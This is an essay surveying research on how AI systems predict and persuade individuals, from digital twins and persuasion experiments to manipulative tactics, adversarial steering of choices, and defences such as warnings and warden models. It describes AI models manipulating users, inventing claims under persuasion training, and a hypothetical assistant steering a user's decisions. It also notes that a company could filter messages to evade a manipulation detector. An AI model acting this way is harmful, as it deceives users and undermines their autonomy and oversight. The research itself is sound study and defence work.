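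How often people give the same answer twice is a sensible benchmark for predicting them, but a predictor can in principle beat it. Suppose a man would say yes to a question nine times out of ten, depending on his mood. Two of his answers would agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), but a predictor that always predicts yes would be right 90% of the time. A predictor that had information about his mood could do better still.

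The larger problem is that a twin can look accurate while capturing almost nothing specific to its person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article. A twin that was one point out on a seven-point scale still scored 0.83 for accuracy, so a twin could score well by staying near the typical answer. They therefore also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers, which shows whether people who answered higher than others had twins that did too.

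| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Two and a half hours of questions about a person improved prediction accuracy by about one percentage point over knowing nothing about them. The gain in correlation was larger, but a correlation of 0.20 is still weak.

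Research in 2026 mostly suggests that language models are poor at predicting how individuals differ from the average. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that digital twins, which are models set up to answer as particular people would, can reproduce the average effect of an experiment but give little information about which people differ from that average. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues asked models to fill in a personality questionnaire as the author of a set of Facebook posts would. Providing the posts did not consistently improve accuracy, and adding more did not reliably reduce the errors. The models often gave scores close to the middle of the scale, so they were less accurate for people who were unusually anxious or unusually calm.

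The twins in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), built from a long-running German household survey, did better. The best models reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59. More information about each person helped, with diminishing returns. The German twins probably outperformed the American ones partly because they answered held-out questions from the same survey that had supplied their information, while the American twins faced entirely new studies.

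Choosing the right information also seems to matter more than having a lot of it. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, predicted whether people would buy products such as fruit juice at a given price. A small model was right about 57% of the time when given a person's whole survey history, and about 62% when given only their answers to seven questions about thrift and taste for unusual brands, plus a rule for applying them. Giving the whole history to larger models did not reliably help. When asked twice, people gave the same answer in 85% of cases. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models across many such tasks, reports that the leading general-purpose models predict individuals best but still have substantial room to improve.

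These tests probably understate what the man's assistant could do. A survey twin has one set of answers and gets no feedback on its predictions, while the assistant has six years of the man's letters and sees how he reacts to everything it sends.

### One step at a time

Poor forecasts of whole lives are compatible with good predictions of single choices. Suppose that a system predicts each of a person's choices with 90% accuracy, and that its errors are independent. If it has to forecast the next twenty choices today, the chance that it gets them all right is

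$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%.$$

If it can watch each choice before predicting the next, it still has a 90% chance of being right about the twentieth.

Steering someone needs only the second, easier kind of prediction. A sailor can cross a lake to the harbour without forecasting every gust of wind, because she can see how far each one has pushed the boat and correct her course. Likewise, a system trying to change someone's mind can send a message, see how he reacts and adjust the next one, without knowing in January what he will think in June.

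Even weak predictions can add up. Suppose the assistant wants the man to think better of the company that makes it, and sends him one message a week. Each message has a 60% chance of improving his opinion by one step and a 40% chance of worsening it by one step. After 100 weeks his opinion has improved by 20 steps on average, and there is about a 97% chance that it has improved overall. The example assumes that the effects last and that nothing else pulls him back. Experiments on steering would have to test whether real messages work like this, but the poor accuracy of life forecasts is not evidence against it.

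Researchers can already make rough versions of the short-range predictions that this would take. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict how 301 young smokers would rate messages meant to help them quit. Each smoker had rated ten messages, and the models were given a profile of the smoker and seven of the ratings to predict the other three. The best models got the exact rating on a five-point scale 45% to 49% of the time, and whether it was positive, neutral or negative 66% to 75% of the time. Models without the smoker's earlier ratings got the exact rating at most 39% of the time. A tobacco company could use the same method to look for the messages that would keep each person smoking. However, the ratings show only what smokers thought of a message, not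 whether they then smoked less.

A system that steers a person by constant correction depends on being able to keep watching him. If the man stopped using the assistant for a year, it would have no information about his new job or new friends and could not correct its course. Cutting off its view of him would probably work better than trying to act unpredictably while it watches, although he would also lose its help.

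### Matching pennies

There are situations in which behaving unpredictably gives complete protection. The standard example is matching pennies, which Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) analyse in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*. Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin at the same moment. If the sides match, Alice wins Bob's penny, and if they differ, Bob wins hers. Suppose that Alice can predict Bob's choice with probability $p$. She shows the side that she expects from him, and on average she wins

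$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

pennies a round. With 60% accuracy she wins a fifth of a penny a round, and with perfect accuracy a whole penny. But if Bob tosses his coin instead of choosing a side, $p$ is one half and Alice wins nothing on average, however intelligent she is. A superintelligence that could not foresee the toss would do no better than a child.

People are surprisingly bad at doing this in their heads. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a machine out of relays that played the game against people. His abstract, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, explains that a telephone company might want machines that adapt because it serves large numbers of people whose needs keep changing. His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version, described in a 1953 memo called "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". It distinguished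 only eight situations, based on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had changed his choice between them. If he had reacted in the same way the last two times he was in a situation, the machine predicted that he would do so again. Otherwise it chose at random.

That was enough to beat most people. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) calls an online version "very difficult to beat". LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes Shannon as writing that the machine was closer to "Poe's method of play than von Neumann's". John von Neumann, who helped found game theory, recommended random play. In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins all his friends' marbles by working out how clever each opponent is and what someone that clever would do next.

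When people try to make up a random sequence, their main mistake is to switch too often, because they expect fewer streaks than chance produces. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) compares theories of this error using 21,975 strings of imaginary coin flips from 167 people. It notes that the same misunderstanding affects investors judging a run of stock returns, and professionals who are reluctant to give the same correct answer several times in a row.

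A physics experiment in 2016 produced a far larger sample. Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, needed unpredictable human choices to set their instruments, so they recruited about 100,000 people to play an online game. Players entered zeros and ones as fast as they could, making over 97 million choices, and scored better if a program failed to predict them. They balanced the two digits quite well, with zeros making up 52.4%, but they switched from one digit to the other 64% of the time, when a fair coin would switch half the time. An opponent who knew only this and always bet a penny on a switch would win $2 \times 0.64 - 1 = 0.28$ of a penny a round on average, compared with about 0.05 for always betting on zero.

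People may become less predictable against an opponent who reacts to them. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) offers weak evidence for this from only nine people, who played rock-paper-scissors against each other and against a random number generator. In a few of the games between people, a player's moves were more complex than anyone's had been against the generator, but in most they were not.

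Bob can toss a real coin instead of choosing his moves in his head. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that making one's own moves random is easy, but recognising that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard. A weaker player can therefore avoid losing without understanding how the stronger one plays.

Few real choices are like this game, because people usually care which option they get. Bob loses nothing by tossing a coin because heads and tails are equally good for him. Suppose the man is choosing between two care homes for his mother, one worth 10 to her and the other worth 4. If he tosses a coin to stop his assistant from predicting his choice, she gets 7 on average, which is 3 less than the better home would give her. He is predictable largely because he has reasons for what he does, and he could become completely unpredictable only by ignoring them.

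Tossing a coin would not always protect him from steering. In the original example, he renewed about half the time when the assistant sent him an honest list of its good features. If he tossed a coin to decide, he would also renew about half the time, so the assistant would do just as well without sending him anything.

Randomness is more useful for checking up on a system. A regulator could test an assistant on dates picked by lot, so that the company cannot prepare for them. A tax office can choose some returns to audit in the same way. The inspector loses little by choosing at random, because it does not much matter which day or return comes up, and even a far more intelligent opponent cannot predict when it will be checked.

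### Predictions that people can defy

Prediction also has a logical limit. Suppose a scientist with a complete map of a man's brain works out that he will order tea. She may well be right if she keeps this to herself, but telling him changes his brain, because he now remembers what she said and her calculation left that memory out. She can redo the calculation to include it, but he may be the kind of person who orders coffee whenever he is told he will order tea. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued in 1960 that a person is therefore never logically bound to believe a prediction of their own choice, even if the brain works like clockwork.

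This does not make the man unpredictable to anyone else. If he always defies predictions, the scientist can get him to order coffee by telling him he will order tea. MacKay's argument limits only what she can truthfully tell him in advance.

Even public predictions sometimes come true. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster who knows how people will react can often allow for the reaction. Suppose that a newspaper forecasts that $x$% of a town will go to the beach on Saturday, and that people dislike crowds, so the share who actually go is

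$$f(x) = 80 - 0.6x.$$

If the newspaper forecasts that 80% will go, only 32% go. If it forecasts 50%, then 50% go, and the forecast is correct even though everyone has read it. Such a forecast exists whenever the share who go changes smoothly with the forecast. The share cannot be below 0% when the forecast is 0% or above 100% when the forecast is 100%, so the share and the forecast must be equal at some point in that range.

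One person's yes-or-no choice has no such middle point, so a stubborn person can always defy a definite prediction he is told. Public forecasts are therefore easier to make about a crowd than about him. That weakens the claim that reactions to a forecast must always spoil it, which is part of the argument that steering people undermines itself.

None of this protects people against a predictor that doesn't reveal its predictions. The man's assistant has no reason to tell him that the message about his father's letters has a 90% chance of keeping him. If a law required it to show him that figure, he might well be annoyed enough to switch services. But if the company could choose which predictions to show, it could use them to steer him. "Most people in your position decide to stay" may be true partly because reading it persuaded some of them to stay.

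### How people behave when they feel watched

Monitoring can change what people do even if nobody uses it to predict or steer them. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the revelations, depending on how he measured the change. Reading these articles was legal, and most readers were presumably just curious. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches also fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

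When the writers' association PEN America surveyed more than 500 American writers in 2013, 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic because of surveillance. Writers who worry about surveillance may have been more likely to respond, so the figure for all writers could be lower.

In an experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed people a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State group, and reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring what they did online. The reminder made people less willing to give their opinion if they thought most others disagreed with them. It had this effect mainly on people who considered the surveillance justified.

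Self-censorship gives a watcher less to learn from, but it is a poor defence against prediction. People who keep unusual opinions to themselves look more like everyone else, and today's models are best at predicting what is typical. Self-censorship can also leave people less informed. Somebody who avoids reading about terrorism knows less when judging a politician's request for new powers to fight it. Some people under censorship find other ways to keep talking, such as coded language, but the readers who stopped opening those Wikipedia articles learned less.

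These studies are about governments, which people have reasons to fear. A friendly assistant may instead lead people to reveal more. The man would probably hesitate to tell an official that he was lonely, in debt or thinking of leaving his wife, but he might tell an assistant that has helped him for six years. The assistant would then know far more about him than Penney's readers were trying to hide.

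## How far people can be steered

A system that can predict someone still has to find words that will change their mind. Researchers have measured how well AI persuades people in conversations with tens of thousands of participants, mostly about politics.

### AI against expert persuaders

The best comparison of AI with skilled humans comes from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each person rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

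The human persuaders had reason to try hard. Some came through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 members of the public. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

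| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted people's views by about 13 points on average. In the first two experiments, it shifted them by 13.9 points, compared with an estimated 9.9 for the best individual human. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. That is a large share for one conversation, but it presumably includes people who only moved from 45 to 55, so many of those who switched may not have held strong views.

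In the fourth experiment, people talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had previously raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6p per person and the AI by 21.3p. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think, at least when the action costs them very little.

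### Speed and the number of claims

Between the first and second experiments, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. But their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could easily be chance.

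The debaters took about 95 seconds per reply and averaged 54 words, while the AI took less than a second and averaged 294. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

One study concluded that AI persuades better than people do mainly because it gives more information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well ($R^2 = 0.89$). The number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well ($R^2 = 0.75$), and people were very bad at telling when their partner was making things up.

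The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, though. The coached debaters made about five claims per conversation, yet they tied with a slowed-down AI that made about 12. Perhaps they chose better claims or something else in their messages helped.

Extra speed alone would probably help an AI little within one conversation. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, came with about 4 extra points. If tripling it again had the same effect, the AI would have to make about 114 claims in 14 minutes, or eight a minute, to gain another 4 points. Someone who reads 240 words a minute already needs over a minute for each of its replies, so reading speed now limits the pace. A superintelligence might do better to find the few claims that matter most to this particular reader. Its speed would still let it talk to millions of people at once, which no canvassing firm can do.

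### Size, training and personal details

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), separated several possible causes of AI's persuasiveness in tests of 19 language models with 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Differences in later training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, and on the study's trend line, a model would need about 160 times as much computing power to gain that much from size.

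One of their training methods resembles what the man's assistant does when it drafts several hundred replies and picks one. They trained a second model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models. A small open model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The leading companies' models gained only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

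Models given personal information about someone were only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. The information was limited to the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party. As with the tests of digital twins, the result may understate how persuasive an assistant with years of someone's letters could be.

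The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. But the model's facts were often wrong. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that persuaded people most, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

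The false claims do not seem to have made these models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive. The models may make false claims because they run out of good ones when they have to produce 25 in a few minutes. The result is hard to classify because offering evidence is normally rational persuasion, but people cannot weigh evidence properly if a quarter of it is false and they can't tell which quarter.

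Training that rewards a model only for persuading people could make it more persuasive and less honest. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), small models learned by trying to change a simulated listener's beliefs. One model's average effect on a stubborn listener rose from 0.49 to 0.86. On one set of test cases, the number of claims the models invented per game rose from about one to more than six. A company that trains an assistant this way could make it dishonest without intending to.

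### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulative tactics in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with them while pursuing a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer one of two funds. In one condition, the researchers told it to use tactics such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. In another, they gave it the same goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

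In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% when it did not. Yet the instructions made no significant difference to how often people changed their beliefs, signed a petition or gave money. On the other topics, the instructions did make some outcomes more likely, such as people strengthening an existing preference for a fund or switching to the other supplement.

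One likely reason is that some tactics make people less likely to agree. People moved towards the model's position less often in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. A simple count of tactics combines those that work with those that backfire. Ordinary arguments may also have accounted for most of the persuasion, leaving less for the tactics to add.

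These links are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have used guilt because someone was already resisting, in which case guilt would look less effective than it is. Still, a regulator who searched an assistant's messages for manipulative phrases would probably get a poor idea of how much influence it was having, since the Sunday message about the father's letters might not contain any.

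The results also varied with the subject and the country. The AI had the largest effect on investment choices and the smallest on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. This may be due more to the cards than to the AI, because the cards in the health studies looked like reviews from other users. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to act, so measuring only changes in opinion would have missed part of the effect.

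### Steering one choice at a time

A system can also steer people without arguing, by controlling what happens after each choice they make. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) demonstrated this early on in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, using neural networks that are tiny by today's standards.

The main experiment was a simple game in which a player chose between two squares 100 times and sometimes won a cent. The program was meant to steer the player toward one square, the target. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it could not make the target pay better.

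1. They trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played without anyone trying to steer them. It learned to predict a player's next choice from the earlier choices and rewards.
2. They trained a second network, the "adversary", to place the rewards. It practised on the first network instead of on people, and earned a point whenever its simulated player chose the target. This let it play far more games than human volunteers could have.
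3. They set the adversary against 157 new people. After each choice, the first network updated its estimate of the player, and the adversary used this to decide where to put the next reward.

Players chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. The adversary put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. As a result, players saw a misleading sample of the rewards, although every reward was real.

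The adversary needed a good model of people to do this. A version trained on a standard learning algorithm got a simulated human to choose the target only 58% of the time. In a second game, where players decided how much money to entrust to a partner, the adversary repaid them generously at first and then kept more and more. When Dezfouli and colleagues gave it a different goal, the same method made the players' earnings more equal.

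Later work got similar results with a simpler method. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a competition in which 3,521 people played the same kind of game. The three researchers won with a program whose rules they wrote by hand. It rewarded the target side in a regular pattern and broke off the pattern if the player tried the other side. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time. This cost them money, since players who split their choices fairly evenly found about 28 rewards and the others about 25.

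Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take this as support for designing such programs from psychological insight. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) instead concludes that mathematical models of learning were the most successful way to shape choices. Both figures are about 70%, which may mean that the rules of the game leave little room for a cleverer program to do better.

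People can learn to avoid this kind of steering, but a system can also learn to adjust to them. In experiments reported in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), a simulated self-driving car cut in front of drivers to slow them down. It was designed on the assumption that they would always react in the same way. This worked at first, but over 36 encounters the drivers learned to ignore or avoid the car, much as Trivedi and colleagues would predict. Sagheb and colleagues then designed a system that also tracked how people's strategies were changing. In small studies with 11 and 20 people, it kept its influence better over more than 25 encounters.

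Researchers are building similar loops for conversation. The program in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) checks after every turn how far the listener's beliefs have moved, and rewards the persuader for the change. It also worked on listeners that were not used in training. But the listeners were language models, and the program could read their beliefs from their internal calculations. The man's assistant would have to estimate his beliefs from what he writes.

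### Years, firm interests and rival voices

Most of the effect of a single conversation wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

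But the man talks to his assistant every day. Suppose that each conversation about some subject moves his opinion by 10 points, and that a share $r$ of the total shift survives until the next one. Just after each conversation, the total shift then approaches

$$\frac{10}{1-r}.$$

If they discuss it once a month and 40% of the shift remains by the next conversation, his opinion settles about 17 points from where it started. If they discuss it every week and the shift fades at the same rate, about 80% remains each time and the total grows to about 49 points. Later conversations would probably move him less, since he would already have heard the best arguments. No experiment has followed people through years of such conversations, so nobody knows whether the build-up from repetition or the weakening of later conversations would matter more.

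Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of low-stakes tests also applies to these experiments. People could lose at most a bonus of a few pounds, and they might reasonably change their minds about the positions involved. An assistant that can persuade the man to support a new bus lane may be unable to persuade him to stop visiting his mother. The AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for those who knew less), which is weak evidence that knowledge offers some protection.

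Outside an experiment, the man also hears from his sister, the newspapers and the rival company's AI. Two equally persuasive systems on opposite sides might mostly cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the systems could still favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for. People might also stop reading. Participants were paid, and few people would otherwise choose to spend 14 minutes discussing tax policy with a stranger.

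### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

All these results come from systems far short of superintelligence. Whether a much more capable system would be much more persuasive depends on how close today's systems are to the limit of how far words can persuade people.

There are good reasons to think that the limits of persuasion are fairly close, at least in short conversations. A listener has limited time and attention, and brings beliefs that a persuader cannot simply remove. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories of communication which hold that persuasion has hard psychological limits. The average effect in their experiments was 9.4 points, and doubling it through model size alone would take roughly 800,000 times as much computing power. Skill seems to be of limited help to human persuaders too. The 2026 analysis found no measurable difference in persuasiveness among elite debaters, although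 some were world champions and others had only reached a semi-final.

However, AI exceeded the limit of about 10 points that those debaters alone would have suggested, by putting more information in each reply than a human could. A superintelligence might find other methods that humans can't use. The experiments tested few of the possibilities, because each persuader was a stranger who had one text conversation on a set topic at a set time. A personal AI assistant can choose the topic and the moment, and can spend years earning someone's trust before it asks for anything. The 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, also suggests that better training can still make AI considerably more persuasive.

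The evidence for a ceiling on how far people can be steered is reasonably good for one short text conversation, where reading speed by itself sets a limit. It is weak for a long relationship. But even a fairly low ceiling would not protect people in close decisions. If a million customers each have a 50% chance of staying, an assistant that raises it to 60% keeps about 100,000 more.

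## Whether people learn to resist, alone or with help

People could protect themselves from a bad adviser if they noticed that its advice was bad and stopped following it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested in four experiments whether people do this with AI. Participants did so only when someone told them the right answers.

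### Learning that an adviser is wrong

Each person first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were of each answer. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day: on which day is it half the size it will be on day 10? (The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting.) They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It was told to argue for a given answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed to make things up.

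The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Some people saw the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. On the fifth question the adviser always disagreed with the person, and Jones and colleagues counted how many people switched to its answer.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
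|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the person had right and was sure of | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the person had right and was sure of | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no measurable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance). With feedback, people learned to distrust the adviser that was always wrong, but not completely. When they were unsure of their own answer, 61% still followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. Given how unsure they were, about 40% might have switched by chance.

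The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because the adviser in that experiment argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question. The people it argued against had answered correctly and were on average 95% sure. Feedback protected people from an adviser with a bad record, but when it confirmed an adviser's good record, the adviser talked 67% of people out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not seen the record confirmed.

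### Why feedback matters so much

A little arithmetic explains why people learned nothing from the conversations alone. Suppose that a person gets a share $h$ of two-option questions right, that her adviser gets a share $a$ right, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = ah + (1-a)(1-h).$$

If she is only guessing, her accuracy $h$ is one half, and she and the adviser agree half the time whatever the adviser's accuracy $a$ is, so she can't tell a perfect adviser from one that is always wrong. If she gets 90% right, a perfect adviser agrees with her nine times in ten and one that is always wrong agrees once in ten, so a few conversations would be enough to tell them apart.

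Jones and colleagues chose the questions so that people had answered half of them correctly, and so that the adviser agreed with them on half of the first four. This removed a clue that people sometimes have in real life, so the experiments may understate what people can learn unaided. But people mostly ask an assistant about things they do not know, where their own answers would be close to guesses.

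People who spotted false claims did not conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the experiment without feedback on questions that people were unsure about, an adviser that was always right in the early conversations persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, and one that was always wrong persuaded 53%. People resisted some of the falsehoods, probably because they were sure of their answers to those early questions. Yet by the fifth question, people whose adviser had told them four falsehoods trusted it as much as other people trusted theirs.

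Across all four experiments, true answers were more persuasive than false ones mainly to people who were already confident. At 50% confidence the difference was about 1 percentage point, and at 90% it was about 17. But confidence is an unreliable defence, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who enjoy thinking hard were slightly more difficult to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not.

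The fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers and gave every participant feedback. The first time an adviser disagreed with a participant, before the adviser had any track record, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and the humans persuaded 50%. Trust in the AI therefore began high and could mainly fall. Participants were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. They thought the bad adviser was about as likely to be making mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. The difference matters because suspecting deception gives a person reason to doubt everything the adviser says, even facts that check out, while someone who suspects honest mistakes may check a few facts.

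None of this cost the participants anything, since Jones and colleagues did not pay them for correct answers, and most were students in a single session. A man choosing a pension would presumably try harder. He would also have to wait much longer to find out whether he had chosen well. Jones and colleagues describe three ways in which feedback can fail:

- It comes late for advice about money, diet or careers.
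- It is muddied for job applications and business decisions, which can fail for many reasons besides bad advice.
- It never comes for many questions about history, politics and personal relationships.

A manipulative assistant could exploit this by always being right about train times, recipes and anything else its user can check within a day. That record could then lead him to trust its advice when he asks whether to switch to a rival assistant.

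Organisations can sometimes get feedback that an individual cannot. A consumer group could give an assistant the circumstances of 500 people who retired ten years ago and compare its advice with how their pensions turned out. The test would take a week, although the assistant might recognise it and behave better than usual.

### Training and warnings

Another approach is to prepare people before they meet a persuasive AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They guess the next word of a text, imitate example answers, and then choose the answers that a reward system scores highest. They also write a persuasive message about losing weight and see how a model learns to use emotional appeals.

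The experiment had 274 participants. The control group watched a video on the history of AI instead of the tutorial. Everyone then met an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no good reason, or recommended a hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%). If half of the people would have given in without the tutorial, about 37% would give in with it.

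This is a good result for 15 minutes' work, but the interval is wide and no real money changed hands. The tutorial also made people less likely to agree to the honest requests. Fan and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasted. They also did not test whether a persuader could overcome it by adapting, because the AI had the same instructions whether or not a person had taken the tutorial.

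Warning people during a conversation may work better than preparing them beforehand. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model flags the assistant's behaviour as manipulative. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with an assistant. At fixed points in the conversation, the assistant flattered them, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in topics they had not raised or gave harmful advice.

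People without the dog followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings that people could dismiss with a click cut this to 53.7%. Half of the people without the dog picked a worse-rated, more expensive hotel because the assistant praised it, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings. Neither a briefing beforehand nor requiring a written reply to each warning had a clear effect, but with only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

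The warnings worked, but they did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages at any time, yet 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Those who followed less of the bad advice did not report noticing more manipulation than the others.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a larger effect from a more detailed warning. Its 488 participants sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who wanted help managing money towards risky investments. After the AI's third reply, half of them began to see labels on its manipulative messages. Opening a label showed the manipulative phrase, the tactic it used and the hidden aim it might serve. The beliefs of people who saw labels moved 3.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

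But the labels came from the manipulator itself, which had to choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply. The interface showed people these choices, which a real manipulator would not reveal. DISARM also tested an AI classifier for detecting the tactics from the text alone, and it agreed with human judges hardly more often than chance. The two judges agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% is therefore an estimate of how much a nearly perfect detector would help people, and nobody has such a detector.

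AI Watchdog's detector read only the text, and its alerts matched the planned manipulation about 80% of the time. Its task was easier, because the manipulation was blatant enough for human judges to agree on most of it. The detector would probably have missed the Sunday message about the father's letters.

Neither study tested a manipulator that adapts to the defence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues fixed the timing and type of each manipulation in advance. The DISARM manipulator varied its tactics and backed off when people resisted, but it did not learn which messages were labelled. A company that wanted to defeat such a tool could run it on thousands of draft messages and send only those that set off no warning.

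### Trusting the helper

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 120 people talked with a manipulative AI, some of them with help from a "warden", an ordinary language model that read the conversation and privately advised the user. A company could deploy such a warden today. In one task, the manipulative AI posed as a broker and tried to sell people a fund with a high fee. Across all tasks, it achieved its aim 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it.

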